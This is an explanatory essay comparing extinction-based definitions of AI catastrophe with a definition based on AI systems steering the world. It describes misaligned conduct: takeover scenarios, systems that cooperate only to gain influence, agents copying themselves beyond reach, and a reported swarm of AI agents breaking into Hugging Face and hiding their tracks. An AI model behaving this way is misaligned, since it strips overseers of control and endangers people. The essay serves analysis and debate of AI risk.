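# Defining AI catastrophe by who steers the world rather than by human extinction

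## What people mean by "doom" from AI

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), "doom" is a loose name for the worst outcomes that advanced AI systems might cause, and a person's P(doom) is the probability they assign to those outcomes. Some people count only the death of every human. Others count any world run by AI systems that don't reliably act in human interests, whether or not people survive. Someone can give quite different numbers for the two meanings without changing their beliefs about AI, so a listener learns little from the number alone.

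The term reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), backed the claim, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. In a follow-up, printed with the original posts in the Hindustan Times article *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Hubinger added that the risk from present models is low. Hubinger was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arising from systems that improve themselves.

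Coxon's post had drawn 164.8 million views by the time Tom's Guide published *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. Within days, the heads of rival AI companies agreed that development should slow down, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering", according to the Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

Hubinger's estimate was more specific than most because it gave an event (all humans dead), a cause and a time limit. Some of that detail was lost as other people repeated it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, moved the deadline to 2030, and the summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* says "this decade", which leaves about three years instead of Hubinger's ten. L'Express, in *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, attributed the 10% to Coxon, whose post gave no figure.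 Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Fortune (2026) ended the quotation at "extinction", omitting the words in brackets, which allow for outcomes in which people are still alive.

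Explanations of P(doom) varied just as much that month. Shendruk defines it as the probability that AI causes human extinction. Tom's Guide refers to a catastrophe "severe enough to threaten human survival", which could include events that don't kill everyone. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. A companion piece, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, gave two estimates side by side: 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, and 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Averaging them would be misleading, because Hinton's estimate was for human extinction and Amodei's was for things going "really, really badly".

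L'Express, relying on a 2023 *New York Times* article, traces the term "p(doom)" to a Boston programmer in 2009 and says that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularized it. The programmer, Tim Tyler, was commenting on the web forum LessWrong about end-of-the-world predictions in general, and wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). A vague "doom" was adequate for that complaint but is less useful for comparing forecasts. In 2024 Isaac King argued in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that people who want to reduce the risk should drop the term. King pointed out that it can refer to AI killing us within 5 to 10 years or within 80 to 200, or to our dying shortly after someone builds human-level AI or only after superintelligence. These meanings differ in timing and in what the speaker assumes, but all of them involve our deaths, so which outcomes count as doom is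 a further ambiguity.

### The vocabulary

The table gives each term one fixed meaning. Ordinary usage is looser.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No humans remain alive. | An engineered virus kills everyone. |
| Existential catastrophe | An event that destroys, or drastically and permanently reduces, what humanity's future could be worth. | A world dictatorship takes power and nobody can ever overthrow it. |
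| Misaligned | Pursuing aims that conflict with what developers or users intended. | An AI system with orders to make paper clips starts turning everything on Earth into paper clips. |
| Loss of control | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. | AI agents copy themselves to servers that nobody can find. |
| AI takeover | Misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power. | AI systems seize the world's armies, power grids and factories. |
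| Permanent disempowerment | Humans survive but lose decisive influence over the future, with no realistic way to regain it. | AI systems keep people much as people keep pets. |
| P(doom) | A person's stated probability that AI leads to a catastrophic outcome, whose content varies from speaker to speaker. | Hubinger's "more than 10%", where the outcome is the death of all humans. |

Misalignment is a fault in a system that may lead to a disaster or to nothing worse than a botched task. News reports tend to confuse it with its effects. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, for example, describes it as models acting without authorization, coordinating with each other or evading oversight, which is closer to loss of control. Definitions also differ in the standard they use. A Hindustan Times explainer, *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, applies the word to systems whose goals ignore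 or conflict with human well-being, while the table's definition is based on what developers or users intended. An AI system that faithfully serves a tyrant is therefore aligned under the table's definition but misaligned under the explainer's.

"Loss of control" covers events of very different severity. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents inside OpenAI, 700 of them by the L.A. Times' count, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, gained control of servers and tried to cover their tracks, but people still ran the world afterward. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, described the extreme case that September, in the week he joined the company's board. If developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it." In that event, he added, "most people could die." Christiano expects the loss of control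 but presents the deaths only as a possible result. Much of the press coverage did not separate dying from having a bad future in this way.

An AI takeover is separate from what happens to people afterward. In the explainer's summary of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, superintelligent systems marginalize people and then, by the mid-2030s, decide that humans are an inconvenience and exterminate them. In between, AI systems are in charge and people are still alive. Someone who equates doom with extinction would date it to when the systems kill everyone, while someone who defines it by who runs the world would date it to when people are marginalized, and would call that doom even if the killing never came.

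### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Even "extinction" needs a careful definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, revises the obvious one, the end of the human species, to the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition covers only dying out early. It doesn't refer to the human species because descendants who had evolved into a new species would be no cause for alarm.

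Definitions of extinction differ on an important case for AI, in which sentient AI systems replace us entirely and flourish. This would count as extinction under Hubinger's wording, "all humans", but not under Greaves's version. Greaves also holds that such a replacement need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. A forecaster who gives a probability of human extinction therefore has to say whether uploads (human minds running on computers) or heavily altered descendants count as human.

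The broader idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that sentence lets in disasters with survivors. Bostrom sorted the possibilities into four groups:

- Bangs: a fairly sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life.
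- Crunches: human life goes on but can never develop much further.
- Shrieks: an advanced civilization arises but realizes only a sliver of what was possible and desirable.
- Whimpers: an advanced civilization drifts, slowly and irrevocably, until almost nothing of value remains.

AI is on the list twice. One entry, under bangs, is a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculating machine, and kills the person who asked. The other, under shrieks, is a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and pursues its faulty goals. That entry doesn't mention anyone dying. So the outcome that some researchers now call doom, a world under AI systems with the wrong aims, has been part of the idea of existential risk from the start, listed separately from extinction.

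Later definitions kept that breadth. In his 2013 version, Bostrom refers to humanity's "potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord, also a philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives this definition alongside both of Bostrom's. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) includes extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and an inescapable dystopia, in which civilization survives but has little or no value.

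Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, use a story to argue for the broader concept, even though extinction is easier to grasp. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everybody starves. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the volcano, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the worst of the damage came much earlier, when the regime made itself impossible to overthrow.

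They then change one detail and give humanity a slight chance of escape. This makes Bostrom's definition hard to apply, because it requires a permanent loss and nobody living under the regime can know whether the loss is permanent. Their proposal avoids this problem by counting any event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where expected value means the worth of each possible future weighted by its probability. Under this definition, the takeover qualifies on the day it happens, even if people later regain their freedom. The term "permanent disempowerment" by AI has the same problem as Bostrom's definition, because people living through it could judge their chances of recovery to be tiny but could not observe that it was permanent.

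Even so, Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend the plain phrase "extinction risk" wherever it will do, since everyone understands it and "existential risk" is jargon. The abbreviation "x-risk" adds to the confusion because it is short for "existential risk", but the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses it only for extinction caused by AI. This narrower meaning lets Gowers (2026) calculate, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, that if mathematicians could lower the probability by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of everyone alive. The same calculation for a world under AI control would require an estimate of how many people would die in it.

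### How the outcomes overlap

Sorting the outcomes first by who runs the world and then by whether anyone is left alive gives this nested picture:

- AI systems with the wrong aims mainly decide the world's course.
  - No humans survive: AI systems take over and later exterminate people, as in *AI 2027*.
  - Humans survive: AI systems keep people as pets, or people hand over decisions bit by bit until they can no longer take them back.
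- AI systems with the wrong aims do not decide the world's course.
  - No humans survive: a terrorist uses an obedient AI system to design a virus that kills everyone.
  - Humans survive, with a ruined future: a human dictatorship makes itself permanent with AI surveillance, or civilization collapses and never recovers.

Human extinction covers both lines on which nobody survives. Existential catastrophe covers all four, though two cases are doubtful. In the first, which Greaves raises, whatever replaces humanity goes on to create a great deal of value. In the second, people survive under AI systems that happen to treat them well, which some would not call a catastrophe. AI takeover covers only part of the top half, because people could also lose their influence step by step without any seizure of power, which researchers call gradual disempowerment.

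The definition under study counts a world as an AI catastrophe if its course depends mainly on the decisions of AI systems that do not robustly pursue human interests, whether or not any humans are alive. We can call this an "AI-steered world." Neither this definition nor the extinction definition contains the other. The terrorist's virus is doom if the test is extinction, but it falls outside the AI-steered world because a human chose the goal. Humans kept as pets by AI systems would be living in an AI-steered world, but they would not be extinct. A person's probability for an AI-steered world could therefore in principle be higher or lower than their probability for extinction.

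Anyone using this definition will want to know what advantage it has over "extinction", which everybody already understands, and what life in such a world would be like. "Whoever is or isn't alive" covers anything from no deaths to eight billion, so the likely death toll has to be estimated separately. If most people survive and live tolerably, it is fair to ask why the outcome counts as a catastrophe. The definition also needs to specify how much of the deciding counts as "mainly", what "robustly" requires of a system that behaves well for now, and whose interests count as human interests. It would help to know what evidence could show that the world had met the definition.

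Converting Hubinger's 10% figure into a probability of an AI-steered world requires two more estimates. The first is how much of that 10% comes from AI systems acting on their own aims rather than from people misusing them. The follow-up about self-improving superintelligence suggests that most of it does. The second is the probability that AI systems end up in charge and people survive, which Hubinger's post did not give.

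## Why some researchers choose this definition and others keep extinction

People who define AI catastrophe by control mostly care about what becomes of humanity's future, and they think we could lose it without dying. Paul Christiano explained the distinction in 2023, when people kept asking him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI and his answer depended on what they meant. He separated dying ("extinction risk") from having a bad future ("existential risk"), and thought there was a good chance of a bad future in which AI systems take over but don't kill everyone. He described takeover as an outcome in which AI systems that do not share our values govern the world. This is a lasting condition rather than the moment when AI systems seize power, so it is very close to what we have called an AI-steered world.

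Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, took a similar position in a talk the same year. She said some people want to know whether AI will literally kill all humans, while others want to know whether humans will get to bring about the great things they hope for in the long run or AI will take control of the future instead. Grace was mostly interested in the second question, though she thought the two were closely related. Her way of estimating the risk therefore didn't require an estimate of how many people would die. She asked how much new thinking AI would add to the world, how much of it would serve AI agents with their own goals, how often those goals would be bad, and how much thinking would go toward good futures by comparison.

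### The case for a definition based on control

One argument for the definition is that the main arguments about misaligned AI conclude that humans will lose control. Anyone arguing that such AI will kill everyone normally has to show first that it could gain the power to do so, which already means arguing for a loss of control. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung's premises include that AI capable of disempowering humanity is possible by 2100, that incentives and poor coordination will lead someone to build it, and that aligning it looks like a hard technical problem. Dung concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity, and mentions extinction only as an example.

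Predicting extinction requires a further premise about what AI systems would do with their power. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in the 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI system with no concern for people would kill them. It could use the energy in the biosphere and the sun for something else, and people left alone might build a rival superintelligence. In the comments, Soares acknowledged that showing we will probably all die also requires an argument that AI is unlikely to care about us at all.

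The relationship between the two probabilities is simple:

P(extinction through takeover) = P(takeover) × P(extinction, given takeover)

Suppose two people both put the chance of AI takeover at 40%. One is 95% sure that takeover would mean extinction, and so gives extinction a 38% chance. The other thinks extinction would follow only a quarter of the time, and so gives it a 10% chance. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, holds roughly this view of how often takeover would lead to extinction. If doom means extinction, the two seem to disagree almost fourfold about how dangerous AI is. Defining doom as takeover shows that they agree on that danger and disagree about how AI systems would treat people after defeating them.

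However, the extra premise doesn't always describe a later event. Greenblatt points out in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that killing large numbers of people might help AI systems win or keep power, so many of the deaths could come during the takeover. A participant in the discussion of *Concrete reasons for hope about AI* expected extinction to follow from comprehensive disempowerment. For someone with that view, the two definitions differ mainly in when the catastrophe starts.

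Defining catastrophe by control also lets researchers accept a good objection to extinction and still discuss the danger, because conquerors have rarely needed to kill everyone in order to rule. The objection is that killing nearly all humans is incredibly difficult, which may well be true. One participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters and specialists debated threats to humanity, thought this was the most common argument against extinction by AI. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, a page from an AI safety FAQ, quotes the remark.

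Yudkowsky presents his arguments as reasons to expect extinction. In *Levels of Doom*, Vladimir Nesov says he thinks many of them would still make disempowerment or worse look nearly inevitable even if AI systems cared just enough about humanity to preserve it in some form. An objection that applies only to extinction therefore tends to leave the case for disempowerment unanswered.

Members of the public raise such objections too. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities analyzed the reasons Americans gave for rejecting a 2023 statement about extinction from AI. Of those who rejected it, 23.4% doubted that AI would cause extinction, though some granted that it might pose other risks. Only 8.8% said AI would remain under our control, an objection that would count against both definitions. The survey probably exaggerates the difference between how common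 these two objections are, because people who had just read a sentence about extinction would tend to respond to that word.

Nesov says the argument holds only if disempowerment is itself a problem of similar importance. Someone who would be content to live under AI systems can reasonably stop listening once they're persuaded that the systems won't kill them. Changing the definition doesn't show that losing control is bad even for the survivors, so researchers who want to keep that person's attention have to argue for it separately.

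Greenblatt makes the more practical argument that, on typical worldviews, whether 25% or 90% of people would die in an AI takeover, and whether literal extinction is 10% or 90% likely to follow, "probably shouldn't alter your actions much". Survivors would still have lost their power, and the future would probably be much less good. Christiano made a similar point in reply to Soares. He found the probability of billions of deaths unacceptably high at 10%, 50% or 90%, so the exact figure had little effect on how much he cared about AI risk. Much the same work is useful in every case, because developers prevent the takeover and its consequences if they can give AI systems the aims they intend, or catch systems with other aims before those systems gain power.

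If people would do the same work under either definition, they have little reason to worry about which one to use and could just as well keep "extinction". This supports the control definition only indirectly, in that researchers may be able to work on preventing takeover without settling how many people would die.

There are also cases in which the choice would change what people do:

- Some measures save lives without keeping humans in charge. Greenblatt notes that failed takeover attempts could kill many people, for instance through a pandemic, and that some interventions could reduce those deaths even if AI systems took over in the end. Someone concerned only with control would see little value in them.
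- Some measures might protect lives by giving up control. The July 2026 blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* expresses concern about safety proposals that rely on ceding more control to a "good" AI. Its author doesn't consider a future under the control of AI a good one, even if people are materially well off. The author feels the same about rule by a small group of unelected humans, which would not be an AI-steered world at all.
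- Delay costs lives if AI could prevent deaths from disease and old age. A person who mainly wants to live a long time might accept a 25% chance of dying in a takeover in exchange for faster medical progress, but refuse a 90% chance. For that person the death toll matters a great deal.

The last argument is that, under a strict extinction definition, humanity avoids doom even if only a few thousand people survive. Greenblatt describes a scenario in which AI systems with only a very slight motivation to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere as they expand industry, while keeping some people in a shelter. A forecaster who had predicted "no extinction" would have been right, though hardly anyone would say that such a world had escaped catastrophe.

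But a definition could solve this problem more easily by setting the threshold at the death of half of humanity, or 99%, than by bringing in control. The people in the shelter would then be survivors of a catastrophe. Christiano gave a probability that "most humans die" alongside his probability of takeover. A definition based only on control has the opposite weakness, because it puts the shelter in the same category as a world where eight billion people live comfortably under AI systems they can't remove.

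### The case for extinction

Extinction is much easier to recognize than loss of control. People who disagree about much else can agree on whether any humans are alive. There are some hard cases, which Greenblatt addresses in footnotes. He counts a person as dead if AI systems alter them without informed consent into someone extremely different, but not if they agree to become an upload. He also requires that the takeover cause the extinction within 300 years. These cases are exotic, but control is hard to judge even in ordinary ones. If officials approve nearly everything that AI systems recommend, and could in theory refuse, it isn't obvious who is running the country.

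Almost everyone also agrees that extinction would be terrible, whereas opinions on disempowerment vary. Nesov argues for looking beyond extinction, but he gives this disagreement as a reason not to call both outcomes "doom", which would hide it. He observes that many people already feel disempowered and feel fine. To them, a future run by AI may look much like a good future, or at least a more realistic substitute for one.

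Nesov also warns against a motte-and-bailey, in which someone holds a bold position but retreats to a safer one when criticized. A person worried about extinction may claim to mean existential risk, which includes disempowerment and is easier to defend. But the retreat gains nothing if listeners don't see disempowerment as avoidable or even undesirable. Nesov therefore thinks that people campaigning to stop AI from killing everyone should keep their campaign about extinction. Nesov does mention some people, though, who want superintelligence for its own sake and consider some risk of extinction acceptable.

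The word "extinction" can attract wide agreement. In its best-known use, a one-sentence statement from 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI describes in *The Problem* as the three most cited living scientists in AI. The sentence gives no probability, date or account of how AI would kill people, so people who feared an AI takeover could sign it alongside people who feared terrorists with AI-designed viruses. A statement about AI systems taking control would have excluded the second group and started an argument about what control means. Because the sentence is so broad, the signatures don't show that the signatories thought extinction was the most likely bad outcome.

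The US public agreed with it too, by 59% to 26% in a Rethink Priorities survey. But agreeing with a sentence takes little effort, and tests of what motivates people have been less encouraging. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 respondents in which risks to jobs and children showed the most potential to mobilize people, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, misjudge exponential growth, and can't connect extinction stories with their own lives.

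*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women all responded well to a message that began with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to kids, moved on to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. Both tests took place before Coxon's resignation post. The post's very large audience shows that talk of extinction can get attention, but not how many people it persuaded.

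This evidence doesn't show whether extinction works better than loss of control, because the tests compared extinction with jobs and children. The Hugging Face story is about loss of control, which suggests people can follow the idea when given a concrete example. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has a chapter on public support for keeping AI under human control, but someone can want humans to stay in control without thinking that losing control would be nearly as bad as everyone dying.

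Talk of extinction can also make listeners suspicious. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that people had used the idea of extinction to portray the whole concern as a corporate PR stunt. He called this demonstrably false because the concerns go back decades, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people who believe in the danger should talk about it openly. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they respond to advisers who would rather talk about job losses, deepfakes or terrorists using chatbots. They argue that listeners are good at noticing when someone is hiding their real concern, and that solving these other problems won't stop anyone from building superintelligence. They also think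 there may be too little time to introduce the subject gradually.

Their evidence that candor works comes largely from Soares's own meetings with politicians. At one dinner, after people raised AI-assisted terrorism, an elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI that could wipe us out and might arrive within three years. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares adds that listeners take the threat more seriously when the speaker doesn't seem embarrassed by it. These are one advocate's experiences, and politicians who agree to such meetings may be unusually receptive. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard, notes that researchers have done comparatively little work on how hearing structured arguments about the risk affects people's beliefs.

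The argument from honesty supports talking about extinction only for people who expect it. If Greenblatt announced that a takeover would kill everyone, he would be hiding his real view just as much as someone who fears superintelligence but talks about deepfakes. In 2023, a commenter raised this problem with Soares, writing that most people care more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed than about who controls the distant universe. The commenter argued that telling them they will almost certainly die would be deceptive if the speaker didn't believe it and wanted to recruit them for the sake of the distant future. Soares replied that he did believe it, and that every plausible future he could see for humanity involved something he would call death.

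That belief is the main reason Yudkowsky and Soares keep extinction at the center. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively in the near term. Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that superintelligent systems would spare us because trade with humans would be profitable. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he points out that horses were still sent to the glue factory once cars arrived, despite the economic law behind this hope.

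If nearly every AI takeover ends in extinction, also counting the takeovers that leave survivors barely changes the probability of doom, and doing so may encourage people to hope for a comfortable captivity. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare their book's title to shouting "you'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend but leave them paralyzed, but nobody would mention that in the warning.

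Soares's values are close to Christiano's and Grace's. He told his critics that he was mostly focused on making the future of the physical universe wonderful, so he hadn't thought in great depth about whether a few humans might survive. In the same exchange, Christiano said that he cared a lot about humanity building a flourishing civilization, not just about whether people literally die. They differ in their predictions of how AI systems would treat people after disempowering them.

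### Which definition suits which purpose

Loss of human control is the better definition for research on preventing takeover because it describes the event the researchers are trying to stop. They can also work together without agreeing on how many people would die. Researchers who work on shelters or defenses against engineered pandemics need to count deaths instead, since their work could succeed even if humans lost control.

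Forecasters should give separate numbers for takeover and for deaths if a takeover happens. A forecast of extinction has a clear meaning, but only people who bet against extinction could ever collect, because nobody would survive to reward the others. Survivors could score a forecast of takeover, provided the forecasters had agreed in advance on what would count as one. Giving both numbers also lets readers work out the probability of extinction through takeover.

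A public warning should reflect what the speaker believes. Someone who expects everyone to die should say so, while someone with Greenblatt's views could say that AI systems might take over and kill billions of people, which is accurate and hardly less alarming. "Disempowerment" is a poor word to lead with, because many listeners won't know what it means and some won't mind the prospect of being disempowered.

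Lawmakers can cite the risk of extinction, as the 2023 statement did, to justify a law, but they can't use extinction itself as a trigger, because no one would be left to enforce the law. A completed AI takeover would also come too late to serve as a trigger. But a law about control can apply to earlier events that inspectors can look for, such as AI agents copying themselves to servers their developers can't reach, or a company finding that it can no longer shut down its own system.

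## What an AI-steered world would involve

AI systems that don't robustly pursue human interests could come to run the world in several ways. They might seize power suddenly and leave some people alive. People might gradually lose influence as AI replaces them at work, in culture and in government. Or people might willingly hand over important decisions and later find they can't take them back. These routes could easily combine, since a takeover would be much easier in a world that already depended on AI.

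### A sudden takeover

In CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, Alex Turner, who resigned in protest from Google's AI division in the summer of 2026, gave the example of a business that tells its AI to make as much money as possible. The AI follows the instruction literally by taking over, using drone strikes and perhaps a plague.

An AI system would need more than intelligence to steer the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines what else a system might need to act on a large scale: freedom to act without approval, access to tools and infrastructure, the ability to keep running, and strategic skill. The safeguards around it would also have to be weak. A system that is brilliant at mathematics but can only answer questions has little influence on the world, so an account of AI takeover has to explain how these other conditions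 would come about.

In *AI 2027*, AI gets most of its power from people who are afraid of losing a race. In the "race" ending, the leading American company finds signs that its best system is misaligned but keeps using it because a Chinese rival is close behind. The system designs a successor that is loyal to it, and the successor is so useful that the government gives it more and more authority. By the time the successor turns on people, it has the factories and weapons it needs. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts down the suspect system and builds safer ones, which a small committee of officials and executives directs. Only the race ending produces an AI-steered world, because the committee's members are human.

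Paul Christiano described a takeover without a single mastermind in his 2019 post *What failure looks like*. Developers train AI systems by rewarding good performance, and some systems might perform well only because doing so gets them more influence. They would keep cooperating until a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster caused some of them to fail. The others would then have less reason to behave, and failures would spread faster than people could respond. Christiano called this "going out with a bang." This scenario can only happen once people rely on AI so heavily that they can't recover when many systems fail together.

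Whether anyone survived would depend on the AI systems' goals and how they gained control. Survivors could lose power in several senses distinguished by the philosopher Adam Bales. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) summarizes them as domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which AI systems undermine people's ability to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. A violent takeover could bring all three. People living comfortably under AI might only be disenfranchised, but that is enough for their world to count as AI-steered.

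### Losing influence step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improves steadily, with no sudden jump and no coup. Economies, cultures and governments have served people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to function. Employers have to offer wages that somebody will accept, and rulers have to keep their soldiers loyal. If AI can do the work people do now, that pressure disappears, and votes and purchases may not be enough to keep these systems serving people.

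In the economy, the process begins when employers choose AI because it is cheaper or better. A company that keeps its human staff out of loyalty loses customers to competitors that switch to AI. A company can copy a good AI worker in minutes, whereas a human worker takes about two decades to raise and educate. Young people who see this coming may stop investing in their own training. As people earn a smaller share of income, they do a smaller share of the spending, so businesses have less reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people get richer while their share of wealth and power shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs.

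Culture has always needed human minds to carry it. An idea that ruined everyone who believed it would tend to die out with its believers, which gave people some rough protection. That protection weakens when AI systems write the books, argue about politics and keep people company, and it could vanish if ideas spread from one AI system to another without passing through people. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts with culture, because people govern the economy and the state using values they get from it. It presents social media algorithms as proof that this is already happening and says they have shifted elections. The only source it cites for this is from 2014, and researchers still dispute how much such algorithms change votes.

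Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and used to lead a team at Anthropic, discussed this history with the podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He thinks democracy spread through competition, because states whose people had schooling and a say in government fought better and produced more. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Governments also have to let people move freely so they can get to work, and they can tolerate protests because most people are too busy to block roads all day. If 30% or 40% of the population had nothing but free time, Duvenaud expects governments would crack down to survive.

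*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to countries whose governments get most of their money from oil rather than from citizens' work, and so have less reason to look after their citizens. The paper says that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, because their rulers share much of the oil money with citizens but give them little say in government.

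When people lose influence in one area, they lose more of it in others. As companies that run on AI earn more of the money, they can pay for more lobbying and persuasion. A government that depends on taxing them is reluctant to restrict them, and looser rules let them replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one system to fix another may only move the problem. For example, if the government pays everyone an income to make up for lost wages, people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) presents a scenario in which politicians fail to stop this in time because they keep rushing to help whichever industry is visibly collapsing and neglect the slower decline in people's economic role.

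Christiano's 2019 post contains an earlier version of the idea, which he called "going out with a whimper." AI systems are easiest to train on goals that we can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, and these can differ from what we care about, such as being safe. In his scenario, institutions get better at hitting their targets while people lose the ability to notice that anything is wrong. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Kulveit and colleagues give further grounds for this prediction. But their argument is broader. Christiano's systems have the wrong goals, whereas Duvenaud thinks people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its owner told it to. A world of obedient systems is one of the hard cases for the definition, because it is unclear whether it counts as AI-steered.

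### Handing over decisions

People may also give up control on purpose because AI makes better decisions than they do. The L.A. Times reports that companies already use AI agents to compare insurance plans and negotiate contracts. David Krueger, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the newspaper that people also delegate decisions about whom to kill in war. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes people becoming mere "approvers" of AI decisions.

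Each step toward an AI-steered world can be sensible. Duvenaud expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT, and thinks voters will at first feel better represented, since good politicians already rely on advisers. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that many reasonable decisions can add up to a bad result if they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change objectives. People would still have the formal authority to overrule AI, but exercising that authority would get harder.

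One reason is that people lose skills they don't practice. Chin and colleagues describe experiments in which participants worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost access to it without warning. They solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. This is a short-term effect on a school exercise, so it is weak evidence about whether a finance ministry could relearn how to write a budget. Not every lost skill is a problem, either. Most people can't light a fire by rubbing sticks together, as Chin and colleagues note, but they can buy matches. The skills that matter here are the ones people would need to check what AI systems are doing or to manage without them.

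Competition is probably a bigger obstacle. A country that took military planning back from AI would be slower than its rivals, and a company that rehired its purchasing staff would have higher costs. The handover may also be hard to see. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over weapons could decline so subtly that nobody notices until people have already ceded their authority.

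### Losing control without AI gaining it

All these routes end with AI systems in charge, but people could also lose control without anyone else getting it. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals must be ones that wouldn't come about anyway. (Nobody controls the sunrise.) They argue that this requires four things:

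- People must be able to set goals and change them.
- They need a working loop of observing the world, deciding what to do and acting.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The parts of the system they rely on, including other people, must have goals that fit well enough with theirs.

AI can damage any of these. Courts that receive a flood of fake AI-generated evidence may be unable to reach reliable verdicts, even though no AI system is deciding cases or has any goal involving the courts. An institution can therefore lose control without anyone else gaining it. Many organizations could also lose control at once. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces, so a fault at one of them could disrupt many customers.

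In an AI-steered world, AI systems direct events. If AI merely caused so much confusion that neither people nor AI systems could direct events, the result might be terrible, but the world would not be AI-steered. A definition that included this outcome would have to count any loss of human control as a catastrophe, no matter who or what, if anything, has control afterward.

### Who would own, command and decide

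After a violent takeover, AI systems would hold the factories and weapons by force, and survivors would live on whatever the systems left or gave them. Human laws and elections would matter only as far as the AI systems allowed. A world where AI systems had taken control more slowly is harder to picture, because so much of it could look normal.

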